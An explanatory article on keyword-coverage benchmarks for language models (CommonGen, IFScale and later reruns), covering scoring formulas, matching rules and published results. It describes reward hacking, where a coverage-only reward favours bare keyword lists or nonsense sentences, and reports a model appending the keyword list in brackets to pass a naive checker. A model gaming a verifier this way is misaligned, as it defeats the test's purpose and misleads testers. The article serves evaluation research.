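# Keyword-Coverage Tests for Generated Text and How Their Scores Can Be Gamed

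## What a keyword-coverage test asks for

In a keyword-coverage test, the tester gives a language model, a program that generates text, a list of keywords and tells it to write a coherent text that contains all of them. A much simpler program then searches the text for each keyword. The usual score is the coverage rate, which is the number of keywords found divided by the number on the list. Each keyword counts only once, even if the text repeats it, so the rate runs from 0 to 1.

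The best-known version of the test uses very short keyword lists. In *commongen lite*, a public dataset for the test, the model must write a "short and simple sentence" that uses all the required words naturally and describes a common scene in daily life. The dataset's example of a good answer for the keywords dog, frisbee, catch and throw is "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it into the air." A counting program finds exact matches for "dog" and "frisbee". It can also accept "catches" and "throws" if it compares lemmas, the dictionary forms of words, as the coverage formula in *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* (2021) does. The sentence then scores 4/4, or 1.00. Most of the problems with these tests arise because the program does not check whether the scene is common or the wording natural.

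### CommonGen

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave the task its standard form in *CommonGen*. The input is an unordered set of three to five common nouns and verbs, called concepts. The output is one simple, grammatical sentence that describes an everyday situation and uses every concept, in any inflected form. The dataset has 35,141 sets and 77,449 matching sentences. They drew the sets from words that occur together in photo and video captions, because a random set such as apple, fold and rope may not fit into any sensible sentence.

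The researchers wanted to test common sense. Earlier tests of it were mostly multiple-choice, and in *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* (Dawson, 2020), Xiang Ren, one of the researchers, says that a trained model can do well on those quite easily because it has only four or five candidates to choose from. A model that has to write the sentence must supply the relations between the words itself, such as who throws the frisbee and who catches it. Dawson quotes one model's attempt: "Two dogs are throwing frisbees at each other." That sentence lacks "catch", so its coverage rate is 0.75. Adding "and catching them" would raise the rate to 1.00 without making the sentence more plausible.

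Coverage was a side measure from the start. *CommonGen* (2020), the conference version of the work, reports that a fine-tuned model called T5-Large reached an average coverage rate of 95.29 percent, against 99.33 percent for human writers. It also reports scores on SPICE, which compares the relations among the things in a sentence with the relations in sentences that people wrote for the same keywords. T5-Large scored 28.86 on SPICE, a little over half the human score of 52.43. The INK Lab at the University of Southern California, which built the dataset, ranked systems on its original leaderboard by SPICE because SPICE agreed best with human judgments.

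SPICE, however, needs reference sentences, and the researchers paid crowd workers to write more than 10,000 of them. Coverage needs only the keyword list, which is probably a large part of why it became the usual score once the lists grew.

### From five keywords to thirty

The keyword lists grew longer because short ones no longer separated strong models from one another. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (Chi, Yang and Klein, 2024) observes that many language models could reach 90 percent or better on CommonGen's coverage test after seeing a single worked example. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) reports success on 91 percent of CommonGen items for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 95 percent for its GPT-4. LLaMA2-13b, a smaller open model, succeeded on 55 percent, so the test could still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but the strong models' scores had little room to rise.

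CommonGen-Hard, which appeared in 2023, keeps the task but lengthens the list to between 20 and 30 keywords. The extra words were meant to require more planning, since the writer has to find one situation that fits them all. Chi and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step and measured an average coverage rate of 44.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 96.1 percent for GPT-4. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) had already reported 95.9 percent for GPT-4 in the year the dataset came out. It reported 76.6 percent for GPT-3.5, far above the 44.1 of Chi and colleagues, but with a different release of the model and a different set-up, so coverage figures from separate papers are a poor basis for comparison. Lists of 20 to 30 words did not stay hard for long, and some later tests use hundreds.

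Accounts of CommonGen-Hard leave it unclear whether an answer may contain several sentences. The description that came with the dataset specifies coherent and grammatical "sentences" containing 20 to 30 concepts, which could mean one sentence per list or several. Chi and colleagues took it to mean one, and their prompt keeps CommonGen's request for something short and simple. The human sentences in CommonGen's test set average about 13 words for four or five keywords, or roughly three words per keyword. At that rate, a list of 20 to 30 keywords needs 60 to 90 words, which fit comfortably in a short paragraph but badly overload a single sentence. Keyword density in a CommonGen-Hard text therefore depends on the exact instruction the model received.

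Longer lists also widen the gap between two similar scores. The coverage rate is measured for each text, and testers usually report its average over many texts. The full-coverage rate is the share of texts that contain every keyword on their list. Suppose a model includes each keyword with a probability of 0.96, independently of the others. Its average coverage rate is 0.96 for a list of any length, but its full-coverage rate is about 85 percent with four keywords and about 36 percent with 25. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, but the pattern holds in practice. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) found that every technique it compared was good at including at least one keyword but performed dramatically worse when all were required.

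Published work uses the names "coverage" and "instance success rate" inconsistently. In *CommonGen*, "coverage" means the average share of keywords found. On the INK Lab's newer leaderboard, for CommonGen-Lite, it means the percentage of examples in which all the keywords appear. GPT-4 scores 97.44 on that measure and human writers score 99.00. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* calls its measure an "instance success rate" for some models and a "coverage rate" for another in the same paragraph. Readers should check how a paper defines coverage before using its figures.

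### Why a program does the counting

A verifier is a program that checks whether a text meets a stated constraint. For keywords, it can be a few lines of code that take very little compute and always return the same result for the same text. Human judgment is much slower. *CommonGen* reports that five graduate students each compared 1,500 pairs of sentences to rank six models on only 100 keyword sets. A person checking thousands of paragraphs for 30 words each will also miss some.

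Verifiers are still standard in tests of instruction following, where keywords are one of many kinds of constraint. *IFHierBench* (2026) attaches constraints to separate parts of a structured answer. In one task, the model writes a news brief whose headline must contain "report" and "policy" and stay under a character limit. The checking code isolates the headline, then runs a hand-written routine for each constraint on that text alone, so a "policy" later in the brief does not count.

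*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) makes the preference for verifiers a requirement. Its benchmark includes only constraints that code can check using their settings and the text, without a language model's judgment. For example, it allows "contains the word ladder" but not "makes sense."

Coherence is half of what the instruction in a keyword-coverage test demands. The sentences must be well formed, fit together and describe something that makes sense. No simple verifier can establish this, so testers who want to score it use either people or a judge model, a language model that grades text against written criteria. *CLEAR* (2025), which reports coverage of up to 99.3 percent on CommonGen-Hard, notes that a model can maximise coverage without writing logical sentences, so it also used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to rate the relevance and comprehensibility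 of the output. A judge model can assess coherence, but unlike a word count, it can be wrong, and its ratings may shift with the wording of the criteria or a new release of the model.

### One list and three texts

A small constructed case shows what follows if the tester keeps only the count. Take these 20 keywords:

> baker, bicycle, bread, bridge, candle, carry, coat, dog, door, kitchen, ladder, letter, market, open, rain, river, sing, table, wait, window

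Text A is a plain little story:

> The baker left the market as the rain began. She had more bread than she could carry on her bicycle, so she wrapped two loaves in her coat and crossed the bridge slowly, with the river high beneath her. Her dog liked to wait at the kitchen window. He heard her open the door and barked, and she put the loaves on the table, out of his reach, because he had stolen a loaf from a chair on Sunday.

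Text B is the list itself, copied out with nothing added. Text C is a single run-on sentence:

> The candle and the ladder sing to the river while the bread and the coat wait to carry a bridge into the kitchen, and the rain and the bicycle open a letter to the dog, because the table is the market of the window and the door is the baker.

| Text | Words | Keywords found | Coverage rate | Coherent? |
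|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the story | 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B, the bare list | 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | No |
| C, the run-on sentence | 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | No |

Text A leaves out candle, ladder, letter and sing, so it fails to follow the instruction and a lower score is fair. But Texts B and C both score higher on coverage, even though A is the only one of the three that anyone would want to read. Text B contains no sentences. Text C is grammatical and uses every keyword as a noun or a verb, so it would probably pass a grammar check, but nothing it describes could happen. The full-coverage rate is even harsher on A because it gives no credit for the 16 keywords A does include. Over the three texts, the average coverage rate is 0.93 and the full-coverage rate is two in three.

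Real systems have produced the same inversion in a milder form. ConstLeven, one of the models in *CommonGen*, has a mechanism that builds the required words into its output. It covered 94.51 percent of the keywords, while the older model GPT-2 covered 79.09 percent. But when the graduate students ranked the sentences for plausibility, GPT-2 came first in 21.5 percent of cases and ConstLeven in 3.2 percent. *CommonGen* notes that ConstLeven tended to string frequent patterns together into a nonsense sentence that used all the concepts, much as text C does.

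If the score is used only for measurement, a tester can guard against this by reading a sample of the texts. The problem is more serious when the score is used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Verifiers can supply those rewards, and the literature abbreviates this kind of training as RLVR. If the reward is the coverage rate alone, and the model's attempts at the list above include texts A, B and C, then each round of training makes B and C more likely at the expense of A. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the bare list is the shortest text that earns full marks and a reward based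 only on the count does not favor a longer one.

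## Choosing the keywords, the list length and the room to write

Whoever builds a keyword-coverage test has to decide which words go on the list, how many there are and how long the text may be, and these choices depend on one another. A page about cooking can easily include thirty words for things found in a kitchen, but thirty words picked at random from a dictionary may not fit into a sensible page about anything, and neither list fits into a sentence of 25 words.

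### Related and unrelated words

For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), people and models wrote stories of at most five sentences around three given words. One set was "stamp", "letter" and "send", which belong to a single everyday event and leave the writer little to invent. The words in another set, "gloom", "payment" and "exist", have no connection until the writer makes up a situation, for example "The gloom in the office lifted when the missing payment turned out to exist."

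A writer can usually find a way out like this with three unrelated words. Longer lists quickly become harder, because in a single scene every word has to fit with all the others. Three words make 3 pairs, five make 10 and thirty make 435. A writer who has found a place for 29 words may find none for the thirtieth. The words are easier to fit into a report or a long story than into a sentence, because the subject can change between paragraphs.

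For every CommonGen set, someone had already written a caption containing all the words. Lin and colleagues measured how closely the words were related using ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts that links words such as "dog" and "bark". In about 60 percent of the five-word sets, the words had hardly any direct links. When they also counted links through one intermediate word, nearly half of the sets had a link between almost every pair. They concluded that the sets were neither trivial nor too difficult.

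Drawing words at random does not necessarily lower the coverage rate. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* reports that GPT-3.5 included all the words in 98 percent of cases when given three random words from CommonGen's vocabulary, compared with 91 percent on CommonGen's own sets of related words. A model can fit almost any three words into a sentence, but the sentence makes less sense when the words are unrelated. A long random list may therefore be impossible to cover without writing nonsense.

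Some benchmarks can screen out impossible tasks automatically. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* uses a program that rejects about 32 percent of the combinations of four constraints it draws, and about 98 percent of the combinations of twelve. The program can detect conflicts because the constraints are formal. For example, a ban on a letter conflicts with a required word that contains it. No simple program can check whether 30 words would all fit in one sensible text. A practical substitute is to pick the keywords from a paragraph that a person has written. The paragraph shows that a sensible answer exists and roughly how much room it needs.

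Individual words also differ in difficulty. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* mixed 200 compound words, such as "jellyfish", with 200 random words and gave models five at a time. GPT-4 covered 92 percent of the random words but only 58 percent of the compounds, because it often split them. One list containing "courthouse" produced a sentence about a basketball court beside a player's house. If one list has many compounds and another has none, comparing their scores does not show how well models handle long lists.

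### How IFScale built its vocabulary

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, took the test from dozens of keywords to hundreds. Their benchmark, IFScale, gives a model a list of words and tells it to write a professional business report that includes each of them exactly. The words come from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers selected them in seven steps:

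1. For each filing, they had OpenAI's o4-mini model list the top 500 candidate terms.
2. They merged terms with nearly identical spellings.
3. They kept a term only if it appeared as a whole word in the original filings, since o4-mini could have altered or invented it.
4. They dropped words that score below 1.0 on the Zipf scale of word frequency, which corresponds to about one occurrence in 100 million words of English.
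5. They merged the inflected forms of a word into one lemma.
6. They removed near-synonyms. An embedding model turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning. The researchers measured the distance from each word to its nearest neighbor and dropped every word for which that distance was below the average.
7. They estimated how hard each remaining word was to generate. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, produced three completions per word, and the researchers averaged their perplexity, exp(−average log-probability), which rises as the model finds a text less likely. They kept the 500 words with the highest perplexity.

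Near-synonyms make a list easier than its length suggests, because a sentence with a place for "revenue" usually has one for "income" too. Removing them solves this but leaves words that are further apart in meaning, and the last step of IFScale's word selection keeps the hardest of those. The resulting words all relate to business but not to a single situation. IFScale's scores apply to this vocabulary, and 500 easier words would probably produce higher ones.

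The researchers tested each model on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10. They repeated each length with five random seeds, numbers that fix which words the program draws and in what order, for a total of 250 reports per model. They balanced the draws so that every list had a similar mix of easier and harder words. If a model returned a bare list, a refusal or a report that a judge model found incoherent, the program tried again.

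A list of 500 words uses the whole vocabulary. The five runs at that length can differ only in word order and the model's randomness, so their spread doesn't measure how much the choice of words matters. To measure that, a tester needs a vocabulary several times larger than the longest list.

### Keyword density

The difficulty of a list also depends on how much text the model writes around it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it had 500 keywords to include. They point out that at this length, every third word would have to be a keyword.

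That slightly understates the problem. As a rule of thumb, an English token is about three quarters of a word, so 1,500 tokens are about 1,125 words and the keyword density is 500 / 1,125, or 0.44. In practice, o3 did not reach that density. At its higher reasoning setting, it placed 314 of the 500 keywords (62.8 percent), or a little over one word in four.

The same sum for shorter lists gives the following densities:

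| Text | Keywords | Words | Keyword density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen Lite's frisbee sentence | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| A long sentence | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| A paragraph | 30 | 90 | 0.33 |
| A page | 30 | 300 | 0.10 |
| A report of o3's length | 500 | about 1,125 | 0.44 |

A 40-word sentence with 30 keywords has ten words left for everything else, which is too few for grammatical English. In the frisbee sentence, seven of the 13 words are articles, pronouns and other small words that rarely appear on a keyword list. A sentence with the same proportion of small words would need 65 words to hold 30 keywords, even if all its other words were keywords.

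How hard a text is to write also depends on how many keywords it must include and how closely they are related. The frisbee sentence and the 90-word paragraph have almost the same density, but four words from one scene are much easier to fit in than thirty that may have nothing in common.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured the effect of crowding in a task where the output does not have to make sense. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 at the full replacement density.

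For strong models, the number of constraints in each passage seems to matter more than the total number. *LIFT* (2026) attaches constraints to separate sections of a document. When it kept the number per section fixed and added constraints in other sections, GPT-5.5 lost only 1.5 percent with each step, Kimi K3 lost almost nothing, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano lost 5.5 percent.

This suggests giving the model more room as the list grows, but allowing a longer text may not be enough. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the length-instruction benchmark LIFEBench in 2025, report that models often write far too little, stop early or refuse when asked for a long text. The safest course is to state a target length, keep the number of words per keyword constant across list lengths and record how much the model wrote. Changing the number of words per keyword changes what the test measures,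 from whether a model can combine the keywords at three words each to mostly whether it can keep track of the list at ten.

### How coverage falls as the list grows

*Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* reports that when GPT-3.5 had to fit random keywords into a single sentence, it included all of them 98 percent of the time with three keywords but only 13 percent of the time with 15. Some decline is inevitable with a longer list, but if the model had kept the per-word success rate that 98 percent implies, and its misses were independent, it would still have included all 15 about 90 percent of the time. The model therefore became worse at including each word as the list grew, perhaps because the words were unrelated and the sentence was crowded.

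The researchers also tried an easier task, asking for recipes and grouping the ingredients so that every list had at least one valid recipe. GPT-4 used all the ingredients in 100 percent of recipes with five ingredients, 80 percent with ten and 45 percent with 15. The share fell even though the words were related and the text was longer.

IFScale shows what happens beyond that range. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models from seven providers, and these are the average coverage rates, in percent, for seven of them:

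| Model | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Grok 3 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

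Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the keyword list grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 include nearly every keyword until the list reaches 150 or more, then become much worse and less consistent (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 declines roughly in a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout drop steeply at first and then level off at between 7 and 15 percent, which the researchers call exponential decay.

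The percentages for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout drop steeply mainly because the list gets longer while the number of keywords they place hardly changes. Haiku placed 39 keywords from a list of 50 and about 43 from lists of 100 and 500. Scout placed between 23 and 34 at each of these lengths. Haiku also took between 9 and 12 seconds per report at every length, which suggests that its reports were all about the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, placed about 50 keywords from the shortest list and about 345 from the longest. Testers should report the number placed as well as the rate, since a model that writes short reports and a model that loses track of the list can have the same percentage.

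Five runs per length are also very few for some models. At 500 keywords, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7 percent with a standard deviation of 40.4. One nearly perfect report and four that cover about 10 percent would produce those figures, and the average would then be far from all five scores.

Fixing the length of the text makes the task stricter. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules stayed the same throughout, including a word-count range and an exact number of paragraphs, and the rest named words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 24 percent with 40 and none with 80. No model exceeded 2 percent at 80. An essay counted only if it followed every rule, so a model that followed each rule about 96 percent of the time could still score 24 percent at 40 rules.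 The fixed length probably makes the task harder because the model cannot fit in more of the required words by writing a longer essay, but Eliav did not compare it with an open length.

Kutomanov objects to using required words in coherent text to measure how many instructions a model can follow. Each added word is another instruction, but it also makes the text harder to compose, and the score cannot separate the two effects. The objection is sound, and it limits what IFScale's curves can show about instructions in general. It matters less for testing whether a model can write a text around a given list of words.

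A tester can at least keep other things constant when changing the list length. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used the same 216 writing tasks while they raised the number of instructions from one to ten, and combined only instructions that do not conflict. A keyword tester can similarly keep the subject and type of text the same and build the short lists by removing words from the long ones.

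### Where a word stands on the list

The order of the keywords should not matter, and it does not matter for people. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.031) between the order in which crowd workers saw the words and the order in which they used them.

Models differ in whether they are more likely to include words from early or late in a keyword list. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* tested 100 random sets at each of six lengths from 3 to 20 words, shuffling them and repeating the test 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13b were more likely to include early words, and LLaMA2-7b was more likely to include late ones. The paper also puts LLaMA3-8b in the late group, but describes that model's plot as falling from the first position to the last, so its result is unclear.

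Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means the model missed late words more often than early ones. The ratio generally peaked at 150 to 200 keywords. At 250 keywords it was 2.33 for o3 at its higher setting and 2.89 for GPT-4.1 mini. At 500, most models had ratios between 1.0 and 1.5, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that an overloaded model drops words from everywhere in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not fit that account well, because its ratio rose from 1.67 at 250 to 1.78 at 500. The ratios for short lists are mostly noise, because a model with 98 percent coverage misses only two words in a list of 100.

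Studies of other kinds of instruction give mixed results on whether position in the list matters. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that all seven models it tested followed word-replacement rules less reliably when the rules came later in the list. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, which uses at most 12 constraints of different types, found almost no effect of position. Shuffling the list for every run is an easy precaution. If the list always ran from A to Z and a model used early words more reliably, "window" would look harder to include than "baker".

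### The 2026 rerun

IFScale's 500-keyword list remained hard enough to be a useful test for about a year. In May 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first ran the original prompt and vocabulary on three of the original models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were within 3 percentage points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 keywords.

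The newer models then reached 100 percent at 500 keywords. Arize saw a meaningful decline only after enlarging the vocabulary to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop keywords at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 covered about half at 5,000. Up to 5,000, GPT-5.5 held 99 percent, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well.

Many of the failures at these lengths were not omissions from a finished report:

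- Claude Opus 4.7 often returned a refusal error. Arize attributes this to a safety filter that reacts to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which become more likely as the list grows. It removed suspect words from the vocabulary and still had to retry many requests.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report.
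- GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report and then stopped, with a polite message that the full text would exceed "the practical response limits of this interface".

GPT-5.5's message was reasonable. At three words per keyword, a list of 5,000 keywords requires a 15,000-word report, and the prompt does not name a subject. At this scale, the test measures whether a model can and will write a very long document as much as whether it can keep track of a list.

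The new failures also complicate the scoring. Arize retried Opus's refusals and reported its coverage for the requests it answered, but counted GPT-5.5's half-finished reports as failures. Both decisions are defensible, but they make the two curves hard to compare. A clearer report would give the share of requests refused, the share that produced empty or unfinished text, and the coverage rate for the rest.

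Arize ran the rerun itself, and its article recommends its own product. The published costs show only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs, so the exact limits are uncertain. The main finding is more secure because Arize reproduced the older results before testing the newer models and released its code and data. Arize also said it intended to write a formal paper, but neither that paper nor a newer run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In April 2026, Distyl AI's *IFScale* project page still described only the original 20 models.

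## Counting the matches and turning them into a score

A coverage score depends on a rule for deciding when a word in the text matches a keyword and a formula for combining the matches. Both can change the score a great deal. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scores either 87 or 55 percent on the same texts depending on the formula, and a stricter matching rule lowers some other models' scores by almost ten points.

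### What counts as a match

Suppose the keyword is "throw". The simplest program searches for that string of letters anywhere in the text. A stricter one splits the text into words and accepts only the whole word "throw". A stemmer removes common endings by fixed spelling rules, so it reduces "throws" and "throwing" to "throw" but does not change "threw". A lemmatizer reduces each word to its dictionary form, so it also matches "threw". Some tests also require the right part of speech, such as "throw" used as a verb.

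| Phrase in the text | Letters anywhere | Whole word | Stem | Lemma | Lemma, verb only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| they throw the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| she throws the ball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| she threw the ball | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| a long throw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| a throwaway remark | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Whether a program has judged a match correctly depends on the instruction. If an advertiser needs the word "throw" exactly as written, a text that contains only "threw" fails. CommonGen allows any inflected form, so a program scoring that test would be wrong to reject "threw" or to accept "throwaway".

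Searching for a keyword's letters gives the most false credit, since it finds "rain" in "train". *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) uses a stricter rule, under which the text must contain at least one inflected form of every keyword. The paper prints two near misses, in which GPT-3.5 wrote "workers" for the keyword "work" and GPT-4 wrote "snowfall" for "fall". A letter search would pass both, but "worker" and "snowfall" are separate dictionary words, not inflections of the keywords.

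Matching whole words has the opposite fault: it misses keywords that appear in another form. The prompt of *commongen lite* includes this model answer for the keywords apple, place, tree and pick: "A girl picks some apples from a tree and places them into her basket." Only "tree" appears in its listed form, so a whole-word program would score this answer 0.25.

Stemmers miss some real matches and count some false ones. The widely used Porter stemmer, from 1980, doesn't match "threw" with "throw". It also reduces "organization" to "organ" and "news" to "new", so a text containing "news" would earn credit for the keyword "new".

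Lemmatizers handle irregular verbs, but they have to infer a word's part of speech from its context. *CommonGen-Eval* (2024), the scoring code for CommonGen-Lite from the Seattle research institute Ai2, uses the language-processing library spaCy for this. The results in *commongen lite* show how much can depend on that inference. For the keywords demonstrate, machine, sew and use, five of the ten models wrote about a "sewing machine" without using "sew" anywhere else, and all five failed. The program probably treated "sewing" as part of a noun. It also rejected "knitted hat" for the keyword "knit" but accepted "suspended rope" for "suspend", even though the phrases have the same grammar. A stemmer would have accepted all three forms.

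The part-of-speech rule is stricter still. One model wrote that a man was "piling up" hats, which covers "pile" but fails this rule because the keyword was listed as a noun. On INK Lab's leaderboard, the rule lowers the share of complete sentences from 92.11 to 83.00 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 82.44 to 72.78 percent for Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. The share for human writers falls by less than one point, from 99.00 to 98.11. The prompt marks every keyword as a noun or a verb, so the models had the information they needed. CommonGen-Lite's combined score also uses the stricter share. For a tester who doesn't care whether "pile" is a noun or a verb, the rule only adds the tagger's mistakes.

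### Omitted words and altered forms

A miss can mean that the model left a word out or used it in a form the program rejects. IFScale, for example, gives no credit for an altered form.

In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, GPT-4 covered 58 percent of the compound words and split 42 percent, while LLaMA-13b covered 35 percent and split 65 percent. If the researchers checked the misses individually, both models missed compounds only by splitting them, not by forgetting them. A reader who saw only the coverage rates would think that both models had forgotten many of the words.

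A tester can separate altered words from omitted ones by running the strict program first and then a looser one on the words it missed. Words that only the looser program finds are altered forms, and the rest are omissions. A clearer instruction about the exact form may fix the alterations, but omissions are more likely to require a shorter list or more room to write. The looser program will also produce some false matches, so it is worth reading a sample of its results.

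### The two formulas

Let *N* be the number of texts. Text *i* has *nᵢ* keywords on its list, and the program finds *mᵢ* of them. The two scores are then:

- **Average coverage rate** = (1/*N*) × the sum of *mᵢ*/*nᵢ* over all texts
- **Full-coverage rate** = (the number of texts in which *mᵢ* = *nᵢ*) / *N*

If the lists differ in length, the tester also has to decide whether to weight each text or each keyword equally. Suppose one text contains all 3 of its keywords and another contains 10 of 20. The formula above weights each text equally, so the average is (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75. Weighting each keyword equally gives 13/23, or 0.57.

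Chen and Wan report both scores for the same CommonGen sentences and call the full-coverage rate "accuracy". The last column below shows what that rate would be if each model's misses were independent of one another. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Average coverage | Full coverage | Full coverage if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.33 | 97.26 | 97.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.69 | 94.86 | 94.8 |
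| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 94.69 | 82.15 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.30 | 72.61 | 69.2 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 87.27 | 55.34 | 57.7 |

The last column assumes that a model includes each word with probability *p*, independently of the others, and so includes all *n* words with probability *pⁿ*. The lists in this test have 4.04 words on average, so the prediction for GPT-4 is 0.9933 to the power of 4.04, or 97.3 percent. The predictions are within four percentage points of the real figures for all five models, which is close given that the lists vary from three to five words.

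With longer lists, the same formula drives the two scores much further apart:

| Chance of including each word | 5 keywords | 30 keywords | 100 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% | 37% |

An improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small as an average, but with 30 keywords it more than triples the share of complete texts.

The formula assumes independence, which means that knowing the model missed one word doesn't help predict whether it missed others in the same text. It also assumes that every word is equally likely to appear. Neither assumption is safe for long lists, because a model that refuses a request or stops halfway misses many words at once, and compounds or words late in the list may be harder to include.

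These departures can change the full-coverage rate a great deal. With lists of 30 words and an average coverage rate of 0.95, the full-coverage rate is 0.95 if the model refuses one request in 20 and completes all the others, but zero if it drops one or two words from every text. The 21 percent in the table lies between these extremes, and nobody can work out the true figure from the average alone. The full-coverage rate can't be higher than the average coverage rate, because an incomplete text adds nothing to the full-coverage rate but may add something to the average.

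The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate average coverage roughly from the full-coverage rate. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* reports 13 percent full coverage for GPT-3.5 with 15 random keywords. Under independence, that corresponds to an average coverage rate of about 87 percent, or 13 words out of 15. Whether this is a good result depends on the use, since a missing ingredient may spoil a recipe but a missing search term probably does little harm to a web page.

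Publishing both rates is best. The full-coverage rate separates strong models better on short lists, where their averages are all close to 100 percent. On lists of several hundred words, the full-coverage rate may be zero for most models, and then only the average shows which of them came close to full coverage.

### Zephyr's 82 percent and 16 percent

Zephyr-7B-beta has two published scores that seem incompatible. On INK Lab's CommonGen-Lite leaderboard, it used every keyword in 82.44 percent of its sentences. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues ran the same model on CommonGen for *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) and found an average coverage rate below 18 percent in every setting. The different formulas make the gap harder to explain, because an average coverage rate should be at least as high as the full-coverage rate. The gap in average coverage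 is therefore at least 64 points.

Jinnai and colleagues suspect that Zephyr's training did not teach it to follow instructions about required words unless the prompt includes worked examples. The prompts did differ in this respect, and in several others:

| | CommonGen-Lite | Jinnai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Two | None |
| Sentence requested | Short and simple, about a common scene | Short and interesting |
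| Form of the keywords | Marked as noun or verb | To be used "as is", without rewording |
| Matching rule | Lemma | Porter stem |

The missing examples probably explain only a small part of the gap. Chen and Wan also gave no examples, yet Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 80.35 percent full coverage and 95.03 percent average coverage. That model is closely related to Zephyr, since both are further-trained versions of the base model Mistral 7B.

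The wording of a prompt has a limited effect on the score. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, tried six wordings of the CommonGen task on 36 models. The average score ranged from 77.09 to 85.84 percent. The two lowest-scoring prompts asked for a sentence "about" the words, while the others asked for one that includes or mentions them.

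The method of choosing the output cannot explain the gap either. Jinnai and colleagues compared several such methods, and the five averages they list are all between 15.12 and 16.03 percent. The stemmer would miss irregular forms such as "stood", but it would accept "sewing machine", which the leaderboard's program rejects.

The paper's sample sentences suggest a problem with the count. For the keywords field, look and stand, the paper prints four sentences from each of five methods. One sentence, "In the field, a look stands out," contains all three words. A hand count finds 7 of the 12 possible matches in the four sentences from beam search, a method that keeps the most likely partial sentences at each step, and 37 of 60, or 62 percent, across all five methods. This is only one list of 1,000 and may be unusually easy, so it does not prove that the program miscounted. Some of the sentences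 fit the researchers' explanation, because Zephyr wrote "gaze" for "look" and "countryside" for "field" even though the prompt forbade rewording.

In another sample, Zephyr wrote a sentence about a farmer without using any of the three keywords, then added "(Field, look, stand)". A program that searches the whole output would give this full marks. Testers should therefore decide which part of the output is the answer and search only that part.

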